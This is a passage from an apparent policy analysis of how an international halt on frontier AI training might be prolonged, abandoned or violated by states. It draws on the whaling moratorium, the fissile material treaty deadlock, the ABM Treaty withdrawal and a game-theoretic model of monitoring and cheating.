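Offering concessions for consent at the end of a halt rewards refusal. In the earlier worked example, the laggard would settle for anything worth more than 0.72, and the leader would offer up to 1.92 to avoid a year's delay. Suppose the leader offers 1.00. The laggard then knows that its consent is worth at least that much to the leader, and may hold out for 1.50. The leader could insist that its offer was final, but the laggard might not believe this, because the leader loses 0.16 for every month it waits. Other members with a veto would also see that objecting had won a concession, and in Finke's scenario there could be more than thirty of them.

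The order of the exchange is also a problem. If the leader hands over the chips first, the laggard can keep them and raise a new objection. If the laggard votes first, it has used up its veto, and the leader can delay the shipment.

Suppose instead that the halt agreement had already promised the laggard a share of revenue worth 1.00, however it voted, and that it could not reopen those terms. Refusing to restart would not change the payment, so the laggard would have no incentive to hold out for more money. It would still gain 0.06 a month by catching up, so it would still have an incentive to prolong the halt.

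An early promise may also be easier to obtain. The Windfall Clause relies on companies being more willing to give up part of a fortune before they have made it, and a leading state might likewise promise more before it knew what the new systems were worth. The lagging state would still have to trust the promise, and Dennis and colleagues note that international commitments often lack strong enforcement.

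The Montreal parties set the main terms before China and India joined, and joining gave neither country an individual veto over faster cuts in chemicals the Protocol already covered. But some bargaining continued, as the parties negotiate a new budget for the fund every three years. China and India also took until 2003 to accept the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, which added new chemicals to the Protocol. Their reasons for waiting may have had nothing to do with money, but they had to consent to each amendment before it bound them.

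## What happened when other bans needed their supporters' consent to end?

The ban on commercial whaling is the closest precedent for a halt that its supporters can prolong. The International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, adopted the ban in 1982 and promised to review it by 1990. By 1994 its scientists had worked out how to set safe catch limits, yet the limits are still zero in 2026. In the long dispute over a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear bombs, by contrast, a state that is behind has used a consensus rule to keep a freeze from starting.

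### A pause with a review date

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) works under a 1946 convention that aims to conserve whales and so allow "the orderly development of the whaling industry". Its binding rules, including catch limits, are in an annex called the Schedule, which members can change only by a three-quarters majority. A resolution needs a simple majority, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) explains.

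In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which then had 14 members, declined, according to the editorial *Whither Whaling?*. By 1982 it had 37 members, and on 23 July that year it voted for a moratorium by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions. All seven votes against came from members that still had whaling industries, and Spain was the only other member that had one, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. Abstentions don't count towards the total, so the ban passed with 78% of the vote.

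The International Whaling Commission (IWC) later gave two reasons for the decision in *The 'moratorium'*. Scientists were too uncertain about the whale populations for members to agree on catch limits, and governments differed on whether whaling was acceptable at all. Only the scientific reason appears in the rule. Paragraph 10(e) of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (International Whaling Commission, 2019) sets catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season "and thereafter". It commits the IWC to keep the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice", to assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to "consider modification". The rule has no expiry date, and no scientific finding would raise the limits automatically. The limits stay at zero unless three quarters of the voting members agree to change them.

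Under this rule, lifting the ban takes at least three votes in favour for each vote against. If Finke's 33 signatories used it to end an AI halt, 25 would have to agree, so any nine could keep the halt in place. A state that was behind in AI would need eight allies to do this, whereas under a consensus rule it could do it alone.

The whaling convention also let a member opt out of a change to its Schedule by objecting within a set period, which a halt agreement might not allow. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to paragraph 10(e), which contains the ban. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Japan withdrew its own in stages in 1987 and 1988, after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds, according to the data company Statista. Norway's and Russia's objections still stand, so the ban has never bound every state with an interest in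 whaling.

### The scientists finish their part

The IWC's Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take from a given stock. It designed the procedure to work with the patchy data it had and expected to get, since poor data had made the earlier system fail.

In 1992 the scientific committee of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) suggested that minke whales, the smallest species that commercial fleets hunted, had become numerous enough in the Antarctic and the North Atlantic to sustain some whaling. The IWC kept the ban. The *Los Angeles Times* article "World Ban on Whaling to Continue" (1992) described the outcome as a compromise that seemed to bring whaling closer and might end the moratorium the following April, but the moratorium did not end then.

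Two years later, in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), the International Whaling Commission formally accepted the procedure and agreed that it "completes the main scientific component" of a system for managing commercial whaling. Members also agreed not to use the procedure until every other part of that system was in the Schedule, which would take another three-quarters majority. The missing parts included inspectors and observers, a way to keep total catches within the limits, and more international cooperation on counting whales. Under a final clause, nothing in the resolution could be read as permission to hunt.

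Members had good reason to want inspectors, because they had recently learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including large numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. A 1992 resolution had already noted that more steps would be needed, so the IWC did not invent the extra conditions in 1994 to avoid lifting the ban.

But the International Whaling Commission (IWC) also refused to allow small exceptions in the meantime. Members voted 14 to 9, with 7 abstentions, against Japan's request for an interim allocation of 50 minke whales for four coastal communities, according to an IWC press release.

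### Twelve years of talks on supervision

A working group began negotiating the rest of the system, known as the Revised Management Scheme, in 1994. Seven years later its members still disagreed about how many international observers to put on whaling ships, how to track the ships and how often crews should report their catches. They also had to settle how to trace whale meat on the market, whether to keep a DNA record of every whale killed and who would pay.

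In 2004 the IWC's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package. For an initial period, such as five years, commercial whaling would be allowed only in countries' own waters. The package included national inspectors and observers, DNA registers with outside review, and a committee to report violations. Paragraph 10(e), which imposes the ban, would cease to apply on a fixed day. Some governments thought this a good basis for further work. Others objected that the checks were too weak, that the package ignored whale sanctuaries and divided the costs badly, and that it linked the scheme to the end of the ban.

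The whaling states had been negotiating over inspections on the understanding that an agreed scheme would let them hunt again. The objection to that link undermined the purpose of the talks for them. If members could approve the scheme and still keep the ban, a whaling state would have accepted inspectors and costs with no guarantee that it could resume hunting.

In 2005 Japan put to a vote an amendment to adopt a scheme and lift the moratorium. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast but received 23, with 5 members abstaining. Members then rejected one plan for continuing the talks by 26 votes to 2, with 27 abstentions, and adopted another by 25 to 3, with 28 abstentions. In 2006 the working group reported that discussions were still deadlocked, and the IWC planned no further formal work on the scheme for the following year.

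That same year, the whaling states and their allies won a majority for the first time in about 25 years. The IWC voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", according to a campaign group's statement that Scoop published as *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. A declaration needs only a simple majority and cannot change the Schedule, so the ban continued. At the same meeting, the IWC again rejected Japan's proposal for a coastal hunt of 150 minke whales a year.

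Further talks, on the future of the IWC as a whole, failed in 2010. Japan had agreed to reduce its Antarctic quota from 935 whales in 2010 to 200 in 2020. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Japan blamed the failure mainly on the demand that it end the Antarctic hunt by a set date.

### How the whaling states responded

Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 without needing the International Whaling Commission's consent, because it had objected to the ban in 1982. Its whalers have since killed more than 11,800 minke whales, according to a report by the Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling.

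Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it could escape the ban only by withdrawing. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 1992. It rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation to paragraph 10(e), in which it promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the supervision scheme were making progress. The promise would also lapse if members completed the scheme and then failed to lift the ban within a reasonable time. Eighteen governments, including the United States and Britain, objected to the reservation. The talks reached an impasse in 2006, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling that year.

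Japan stayed in the IWC and hunted under a provision that lets members kill whales for research. It killed 17,637 whales this way between 1987 and 2019, according to Statista, and many governments regarded the research as a cover for commercial whaling. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the scientific aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales killed.

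In September 2018 Japan made its last attempt to change the rules of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) as a member. Its package would have set up a committee on sustainable whaling, allowed catches from stocks that the Scientific Committee considered healthy, and let a simple majority amend the Schedule, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The IWC reported that the package lost by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions, so it would have failed even under the simple majority rule Japan wanted. A day earlier members had voted 40 to 27, with 4 abstentions, to reaffirm the importance of the moratorium. Japan left the IWC in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunt and moved to commercial whaling in its own waters.

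The ban survived these departures and exceptions. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed about 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), another campaign group. In the 1960s, whalers killed nearly 70,000 in a single year. An AI halt could not survive violations so easily, because a single state might undo it by secretly training a far more capable system.

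The dispute has continued since Japan left. At the IWC's 2024 meeting in Lima, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on managing a whaling industry but could not get consensus (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). At the 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, it proposed another on the "sustainable use" of whales, co-sponsored by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. That proposal was dropped on the last day, 2 October (Mongabay, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026).

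The three-quarters rule also obstructs opponents of whaling. At Hobart, a proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary, first made in the late 1990s, fell four votes short, according to *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, a report by the German news agency dpa in the Rhein-Zeitung. Environmental groups quoted in the report say Japan still has influence in the IWC through allied African and Caribbean states. Any country that accepts the convention can join and vote, so both sides have been able to gain votes as the membership has grown from 14 to 89.

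### What changed when the science was done

Before 1994, both sides could say that they were waiting for a reliable way to set catch limits. After scientists developed one, the objections shifted to inspection, cost, animal welfare, research whaling and sanctuaries. Several of these were reasonable, and the Soviet whaling record made the case for inspection hard to dismiss.

Some governments, however, oppose whaling for reasons that no inspection scheme could address. Britain's environment department, Defra, called commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*. A government that holds this view has no reason to vote for a catch limit above zero, however well inspectors count the catch. It could still take part in the talks on observers and DNA registers, and raise sound objections there. A whaling state would have had trouble telling whether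 better inspections would ever satisfy a particular objector.

Japan complained in 2018 that it had taken part in such discussions sincerely for 30 years while the IWC failed to make the necessary decisions. The complaint assumes that the review promised in 1982 was a commitment to restart whaling when the science allowed, but paragraph 10(e) committed members only to consider a change. Opponents of whaling could consider one and decline, and they were the larger group in the votes of 2005 and 2018. The voting rule therefore explains only part of the ban's survival. It mattered most in 2006, when a bare majority thought the moratorium unnecessary but could not end it.

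An AI halt with a safety condition could go the same way. Suppose the parties agree to review the halt once researchers have solved alignment. When the researchers succeed, a state that is behind raises concerns about data centre inspections, monitoring costs or employment. Each might be a real problem, and the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves room to add such concerns. Unless the agreement requires training to resume once alignment is found to be solved, solving it only strengthens the leading state's argument for ending the halt.

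### Pakistan and the fissile material treaty

The state that has blocked talks on fissile material sees itself as behind its main rival, whereas the states that blocked change in the whaling dispute had no rival to catch up with.

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. The proposed treaty would ban its production for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva would negotiate the treaty. Its 65 members include every state with nuclear weapons, and it decides by consensus, even on its annual agenda and programme of work.

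In 1995 the conference agreed on terms for the talks, known as the Shannon mandate after Gerald Shannon, the Canadian ambassador who arranged them. The mandate called for a treaty that was "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2012), an expert group on nuclear policy. It did not settle whether the treaty would cover material that states already had. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, states that want to include these stocks tend to call it a "fissile material treaty", while those that want only to end production tend to call it a "cut-off treaty".

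On 29 May 2009, after 12 years of deadlock, the conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations. Pakistan then raised objections that kept the talks from starting. It held out that year against joint pressure from Britain, China, Russia and the United States, according to a news report on DefenceTalk. The American delegate called its objections "procedural fault finding". In January 2010 Pakistan blocked the year's agenda, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Here We Go Again* (2010).

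Pakistan soon gave up the procedural arguments and openly explained its position. Its ambassador said it could not accept negotiations "in the foreseeable future" (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks on a Fissile Material*, 2010). A month later, Pakistan told the conference that it had to respond to its neighbour's capabilities, whatever the neighbour's intentions, and pointed to India's 1974 nuclear test (UN Geneva, *Secretary-General of the Conference Urges All Countries to Show Flexibility*, 2010).

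If production stopped everywhere, each state would keep its existing stocks, and Pakistan says that India's are larger. *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, a later statement to the UN from Pakistan's Mission in Geneva, said that a treaty which only ended future production would "perpetuate asymmetries". It also criticised states that cooperate on nuclear energy with a South Asian country that has large stocks outside international safeguards. In 2011 Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, had objected to American support for admitting India to the groups that control nuclear exports, according to USIP's *Bleak Outlook for 2011 Conference on Disarmament* (2011). Pakistan was thus worried that a freeze would preserve the gap and that outside help might widen it.

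Pakistan's position is close to that of a state asked to join a strict AI freeze while export controls continue. Pakistan wants existing stocks of fissile material included. Zughni's *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again* reports that Akram said in March 2012 that he could not accept talks that did not clearly cover reducing them. A state behind in AI might likewise insist that the leader delete its most capable models or hand over some of its chips before the halt begins.

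There is less evidence that Pakistan has tried to trade its consent for concessions on other issues. Its complaint about India's nuclear trade suggests that it linked the treaty to other questions, but its most consistent demand, that the treaty cover existing stocks, is about the treaty itself. It is also unclear how much Pakistan's veto alone has prevented. The conference had already been deadlocked for 12 years before 2009, so some other dispute might have stopped the talks even if Pakistan had given way.

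Other governments have looked for ways to negotiate outside the conference, which willing states are free to do. Pakistan warned in July 2011 that it would boycott any such talks, according to The Express Tribune's *Un conference on disarmament* (2011). A treaty without Pakistan would not limit its production, and India would have an obvious reason to stay out too.

The position has barely changed since, and negotiations on the treaty have not begun more than 30 years after the Shannon mandate. At the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025, Pakistan voted for the annual resolution on the conference but against the paragraph that recalled the 2009 programme of work. In August 2026 it took over the presidency of the conference for the last part of the year's session, which included steering the annual report, according to Arab News' *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference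 to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization* (2026). The treaty was still among the conference's long-standing issues, and Pakistan was also due to lead consultations on the 2027 agenda, as Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency* reported.

### How far the comparison goes

| | Whaling ban | Fissile material treaty | AI halt under a consensus rule |
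|---|---|---|---|
| Who blocked change | Members opposed to whaling, with more than a quarter of the votes | Pakistan, since 2009 | Any party could, including a laggard |
| Why | Doubts about supervision, and opposition to killing whales at all | A production ban would preserve India's larger stocks | Safety doubts, time to catch up or the hope of payment |
| Default outcome | The ban continues | Production for weapons stays legal | The halt continues, under most drafts |
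| How the states that wanted change responded | Norway hunted under its objection, Iceland left and came back with a reservation, and Japan hunted under research permits before leaving | Joint pressure and attempts to move the talks elsewhere | Unknown |

The whaling ban continues by default, as the AI halt would, but its supporters had a different motive from states behind in AI. They were not trying to catch up with Norway or Japan, most had no whaling industry to protect, and delay gave them nothing they could use against a rival. Whaling also gives a country no strategic advantage, so other governments could tolerate a few states that carried on. They would be less likely to tolerate a state that resumed frontier AI training, and the leading state would have more to gain by resuming. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences,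 an interest closer to those at stake in an AI halt.

Pakistan's motive for blocking a freeze on fissile material production resembles the motive a state behind in AI might have for prolonging a halt. But Pakistan is preventing a freeze from starting, which leaves it free to produce more material, whereas a state that refused to end an AI halt would remain under the halt. Pakistan's conduct is therefore better evidence that a lagging state may refuse to join a strict freeze than that it would prolong one it had already joined.

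Both disputes are also well known because they never ended. Governments have lifted other restrictions without much argument, but those cases get less attention. Two deadlocks chosen because they resemble the problem cannot establish a rule or show how often a ban outlasts the reasons for it.

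## Would the leaders leave or cheat?

If a laggard blocked the restart, a state that leads in AI could wait, withdraw openly or train in secret. Japan argued inside the whaling commission for three decades before it left, but a leader in AI would have more to lose by waiting than Japan did.

### What leaving would save

In the earlier worked example, the leader stays and complies. Suppose instead that it can withdraw at a loss of 1.0, in the same invented units, from sanctions, damaged trade and its rivals' return to racing. Waiting out the laggard's year would mean a loss of 1.92, so the leader would leave at once and be 0.92 better off.

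The leader would put up with a shorter delay. It loses 0.16 a month, so it would rather wait than leave if it could be sure of restarting within 6.25 months. The laggard could offer that and gain 0.06 a month in the meantime. But after 6.25 months the laggard would still be almost three months behind, and it could block the restart again. The leader would then lose only 0.92 by waiting the remaining 5.75 months, which is less than it would lose by leaving, so it would stay and the laggard would get its full year of delay. A leader that foresaw this would not trust the offer and would leave at the start.

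A restart date that neither side could change would solve the problem. If training resumed automatically after five months, the leader would lose 0.80 instead of 1.0, and the laggard would gain 0.30 compared with an immediate restart. The laggard would prefer the fixed date as long as it expected to do worse in a renewed race. That might not be the case if other countries punished the leader for leaving and gave their business to the laggard.

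The size of the exit cost matters to both sides:

| Exit cost | Leader's response to a year-long block | Longest fixed delay it would accept | Most it would pay for consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leaves at once | 1.25 months | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | Leaves at once | 6.25 months | 1.00 |
| 1.8 | Leaves at once | 11.25 months | 1.80 |
| 2.5 | Waits | The full year | 1.92 |

A high exit cost keeps the leader in the halt, but it also strengthens the bargaining position of a state that blocks the halt's end. At an exit cost of 0.2, the laggard's veto is worth very little because the leader would leave before paying much for consent. At 2.5, the laggard can take its full year or charge the leader up to 1.92 to give it up.

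In the example the safety work is complete, so a high penalty for leaving only helps the laggard. If the leader had declared the work complete too early, the same penalty would prevent a reckless restart. Drafters can't write a penalty that applies only to reckless departures unless the parties agree on how to recognise them.

### What the drafts demand of a state that leaves

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets harsh terms for leaving. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or hand them over to a custodian approved by the Executive Council. The Council decides by consensus, so a laggard with a seat on it would help choose where the leader's chips went.

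A leader that left the agreement lawfully would have no chips to train on, so it could train only by keeping chips in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, other parties would first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a party could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotaging the AI project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That party would need credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence, but not the Council's prior permission.

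Probably no one would do this to the United States. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are the sanctions on Iran and North Korea, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the sabotage and airstrikes against Iran's nuclear sites. None of those countries was a great power. An attack on American data centres could start a war between nuclear states, and both governments would know it. The Council could also call for sanctions, but if it needs consensus to find a violation, the accused member could block the finding.

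Scher and colleagues concede that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite UN sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Such devices might leave a leader no choice but to wait, and would also give the laggard a veto that the leader could not get around.

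Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months. He is planning for a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when construction began could train again by the time the data centre was ready. Without such an outsider, Finke would include no withdrawal clause. He does not discuss a leader that wants to leave because a laggard has blocked the restart.

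A notice period raises the exit cost, because the leader stays idle while the laggard keeps catching up. In the worked example, four months' notice would add 0.64 to the exit cost, for a total of 1.64, and the leader would still leave. Six months' notice would bring the total to 1.96, slightly more than the cost of waiting, so the leader would stay. With twelve months' notice, the laggard would catch up on the day the leader could resume training.

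A leader could get around the notice period by giving notice early, before anyone had refused a restart, and cancelling it if the parties agreed to one. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and cancelled it before the period ended, according to Finke. It withdrew in 2003, though many parties don't recognise the withdrawal. If every member of a halt kept a notice running as a precaution, the notice period would no longer protect anyone.

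### How the United States left the ABM Treaty

A leading state left an agreement that restricted a technology it wanted when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002. The 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, but it had to state what those events were, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* explains.

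President George W. Bush had discussed moving beyond the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russian president Vladimir Putin over many months, but Russia objected. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from attacks by terrorists or rogue states. In the official note, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, the United States declared that it had to develop, test and deploy missile defences. The withdrawal took effect six months later, on 13 June 2002 (Bush, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2002).

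The United States could withdraw from the ABM Treaty without other states agreeing that the events it cited were extraordinary. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed it. If the state leading in AI were blocked from restarting training, it could likewise describe the lagging state's progress as a threat to its supreme interests. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses almost the same words as the ABM Treaty and also leaves the judgement to the state that wants to withdraw.

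The United States faced few consequences at the time for leaving the ABM Treaty. Knox (2001) reported for the news agency AFP that Russia, China and important American allies all opposed the decision. But Putin said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could already get through missile defences. In its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001), the White House welcomed his remark and said both countries remained committed to deep cuts in their nuclear forces.

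A state that was behind in AI might be much less relaxed than Russia was. Russia could already defeat the technology that the United States wanted to build, but the state that was behind might have no answer to a much more capable AI system. It would have more reason to retaliate, so leaving would harm the leader more.

The six-month notice period also mattered less than it would in an AI halt. The United States could not carry out the tests that the treaty prohibited during those six months, according to Associated Press' *Bush notifies Russia he is scuttling 1972 arms control treaty*. But PBS (2001) reported that it had been testing parts of its missile defence system while still a party, and that Bush announced the withdrawal just over a week after the third successful test. Six months was also a short time in a programme that would take years, whereas a laggard in the worked example closes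 half the gap in that time.

### Training in secret

The leader might also stay in the agreement and cheat. Suppose a secret programme would let it avoid the whole loss from waiting, but it would lose 2.0 if someone discovered the programme. (The first assumption favours cheating, since a secret programme would probably be smaller than an open one and could not sell products.) With a 50% chance of discovery, the leader would lose 1.0 on average by cheating, the same as by leaving. If it thought discovery was less likely than that, it would rather cheat than leave.

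If negotiators then raised the penalty for leaving to 1.8 and left the penalty for cheating unchanged, a leader would do better to cheat than to leave whenever the chance of discovery was below 90%. Making withdrawal harder can therefore lead a blocked leader to cheat in secret. Finke makes a related argument about sovereignty, that a state with too little freedom within an agreement is more likely to violate it. Finke thinks a violation would not take much when other signatories cannot physically stop the state's chips.

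Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice the power lines and heat of a large hidden data centre. One of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 700 watts, so a hundred thousand would need 70 megawatts before cooling. Small research projects are harder to find, but Scher and colleagues hope that some people involved would fear superintelligence enough to report the work, and they propose offering whistleblowers asylum.

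Their draft also provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, but the Council must approve each one by consensus. The United States or China could therefore refuse to let inspectors into its facilities. The two governments would have to rely on their own intelligence services, though a refusal would look suspicious.

A state can prefer cheating on a treaty to leaving it. The Biological Weapons Convention allows withdrawal with three months' notice, and no party has withdrawn. Yet several have accused one another of violations, and Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to one, as Finke notes. A biological weapons laboratory is easier to hide than a missile interceptor test. Secret AI research would probably be more like the laboratory, while a training run on a hundred thousand chips would be more like the missile test.

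### Gan's agreement game

A leader might also leave because it feared the laggard was cheating. Gan models this as a game between two governments, each of which can pause or advance its AI programme. A government's payoff depends on whether it survives, how much strategic control it wins and what it spends. Gan values survival at 1 and control at 4. The two sides split control evenly unless only one advances. The assumed risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2.

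If both pause, each receives (1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and receive 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

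Monitoring can change the result. The governments pay for a level of monitoring *m*, the average number of times per month that it would expose cheating. The response window *w* is how long a government has to act before a cheating government overtakes it. The chance that monitoring exposes the cheating in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). If it does, the other government restarts training and both receive the racing payoff of 1.0. If not, the cheating government gets 3.2.

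Cheating must not pay more on average than the 2.5 from complying. This gives the deterrence bound, the least monitoring that keeps both sides honest:

*m* ≥ (1/*w*) × ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383/*w*

Each government must also prefer paying for the monitoring to racing. Monitoring costs each of them 27*m*, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so the participation bound is

*m* ≤ 1.5/27 = 0.0556

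The governments can deter cheating and still do better than racing only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan takes the follower's catch-up time as the window, which shrinks as chips accumulate during the pause and falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 18, the two governments can still deter cheating and keep a payoff of 1.04 each, barely more than the 1.0 from racing. By month 24, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would leave each of them only 0.70, so they would reject it.

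The date moves a great deal with the price of monitoring and with the time a government needs to restart after an alarm:

| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable window, with an instant restart | Last month of cooperation, with an instant restart | With a one-month delay | With a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.45 months | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
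| Double the baseline | 13.79 months | Never | Never | Never |

At double the cost, the governments would need a window of 13.79 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day. At half the cost, month 31.8 is when the time left in the example's 36-month pause equals the follower's catch-up time. After that, the leader restarts on schedule before a cheat could overtake it, so the game no longer applies. Unlike the 18.9, the 31.8 does not mark a failure of cooperation.

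Monitoring in this model can also deter cheating without being likely to catch it. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of exposing a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but if the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. To hold that chance to 10%, a government would need a monitoring rate of about 0.19 exposures a month, more than three times what either side would pay for.

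### What the game leaves out

In Gan's game, the pause ends on a set date, or earlier if monitoring exposes a cheat. Gan does not model a vote on restarting, renewal or renegotiation, so no state can block the end. The 18.9 months therefore show how long two governments would keep to an agreement that neither was trying to prolong, and do not directly measure how long a leader would tolerate a veto.

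A veto would probably make matters worse. In the game, the fixed end date protects the leader in the last few months, because too little time remains for a cheater to catch up. If a laggard could extend the pause indefinitely, the leader would lose that protection and the response window would keep shrinking.

The governments would also have less to gain from the pause once safety work was finished. Gan does not calculate this case, but it can be calculated from the formulas. Suppose the risk of catastrophe fell to 15% whether one country advanced or both did, with the other inputs unchanged. The payoff would then be 1.75 for racing and 3.45 for successful cheating, while the payoff for pausing would still be 2.5. The governments would need a response window of about 29 months, compared with the 12 they start with. If a laggard prolonged a halt after the danger had largely passed, the two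 sides might no longer be willing to pay for the inspections that kept each other from cheating.

The numbers also depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence to guide them, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Other assumptions make cooperation look either easier or harder:

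- Monitoring never raises a false alarm, and everyone believes what it finds.
- A government that starts cheating cannot stop or hide it again.
- Being overtaken counts as losing, even though the leader in Gan's simulation would still finish first after restarting.
- The leader's own secret programme would need a fixed 12 months to succeed. If that time also shrank as chips accumulated, cooperation could end at month 12.4.
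- Each side expects half of the control in an open race. If the follower expected only 40%, it would gain less by cooperating, and the last date would fall to month 2.9.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed even when it is possible. If each government expects the other to race, racing is still its best reply, and nothing in the game implies that they would settle on the better outcome. Repeated dealings might make cooperation easier than in a single round. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would also make it easier, moving the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to 25.5.

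Plan A's pause and the first phase of Finke's agreement would each last five years. In Gan's baseline, the parties would need cheaper monitoring or some other improvement long before either ended.

### Why a leader might stay

In the worked example, the restart is safe. A real government might still have doubts after a favourable report from its scientists, and these could outweigh what it loses by waiting. If the leader valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 units, and thought that restarting in a race instead of by agreement would add one percentage point of risk, its expected loss from leaving would rise by 1.0 to 2.0. That would slightly exceed the 1.92 it loses by waiting, so it would stay.

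Many AI researchers think the risk is larger than that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperformed humans at every task. They were not judging AI systems that had been through years of safety work, so their answers are better evidence of why a government would join a halt than of whether it would still be afraid at the end.

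However, fear of a race can also make it harder to deter the follower from cheating. When Gan replaces the game's milder risks with those from the simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join such a race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race survivable enough. At the baseline cost of monitoring, cooperation works only from then until month 10.4.

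The threat of retaliation also gives the leader a reason to stay, since the laggard would be unlikely to keep its own chips idle for long after the leader left. In 2019 the United States, citing Russian violations, withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. If the rules of the halt had let the laggard catch up, it would also resume from a better position than it had held when the halt began.

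Finke expects reputation to restrain great powers more than material penalties would. A state that broke a major agreement would find it harder to get others to sign or keep the next one. But Finke adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which is uncertain. A leader that expected AI to make it largely self-sufficient would care less what its trading partners thought.

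Voters could also discourage a president from leaving a halt. According to Finke, polls from 2023 to 2025 suggest that limits on AI could win public support in the United States and Britain, though Finke found little data for most other countries. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. A president who left a halt because an expert panel had approved a restart would have met only the first condition.

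But public opinion may not bind a later government. The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, rejoined soon afterwards, and gave notice again four years later. A laggard that blocked a restart would have to consider the next American president's view of the halt as well as the current one's.

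## Which resumption criteria would make delay pay less?

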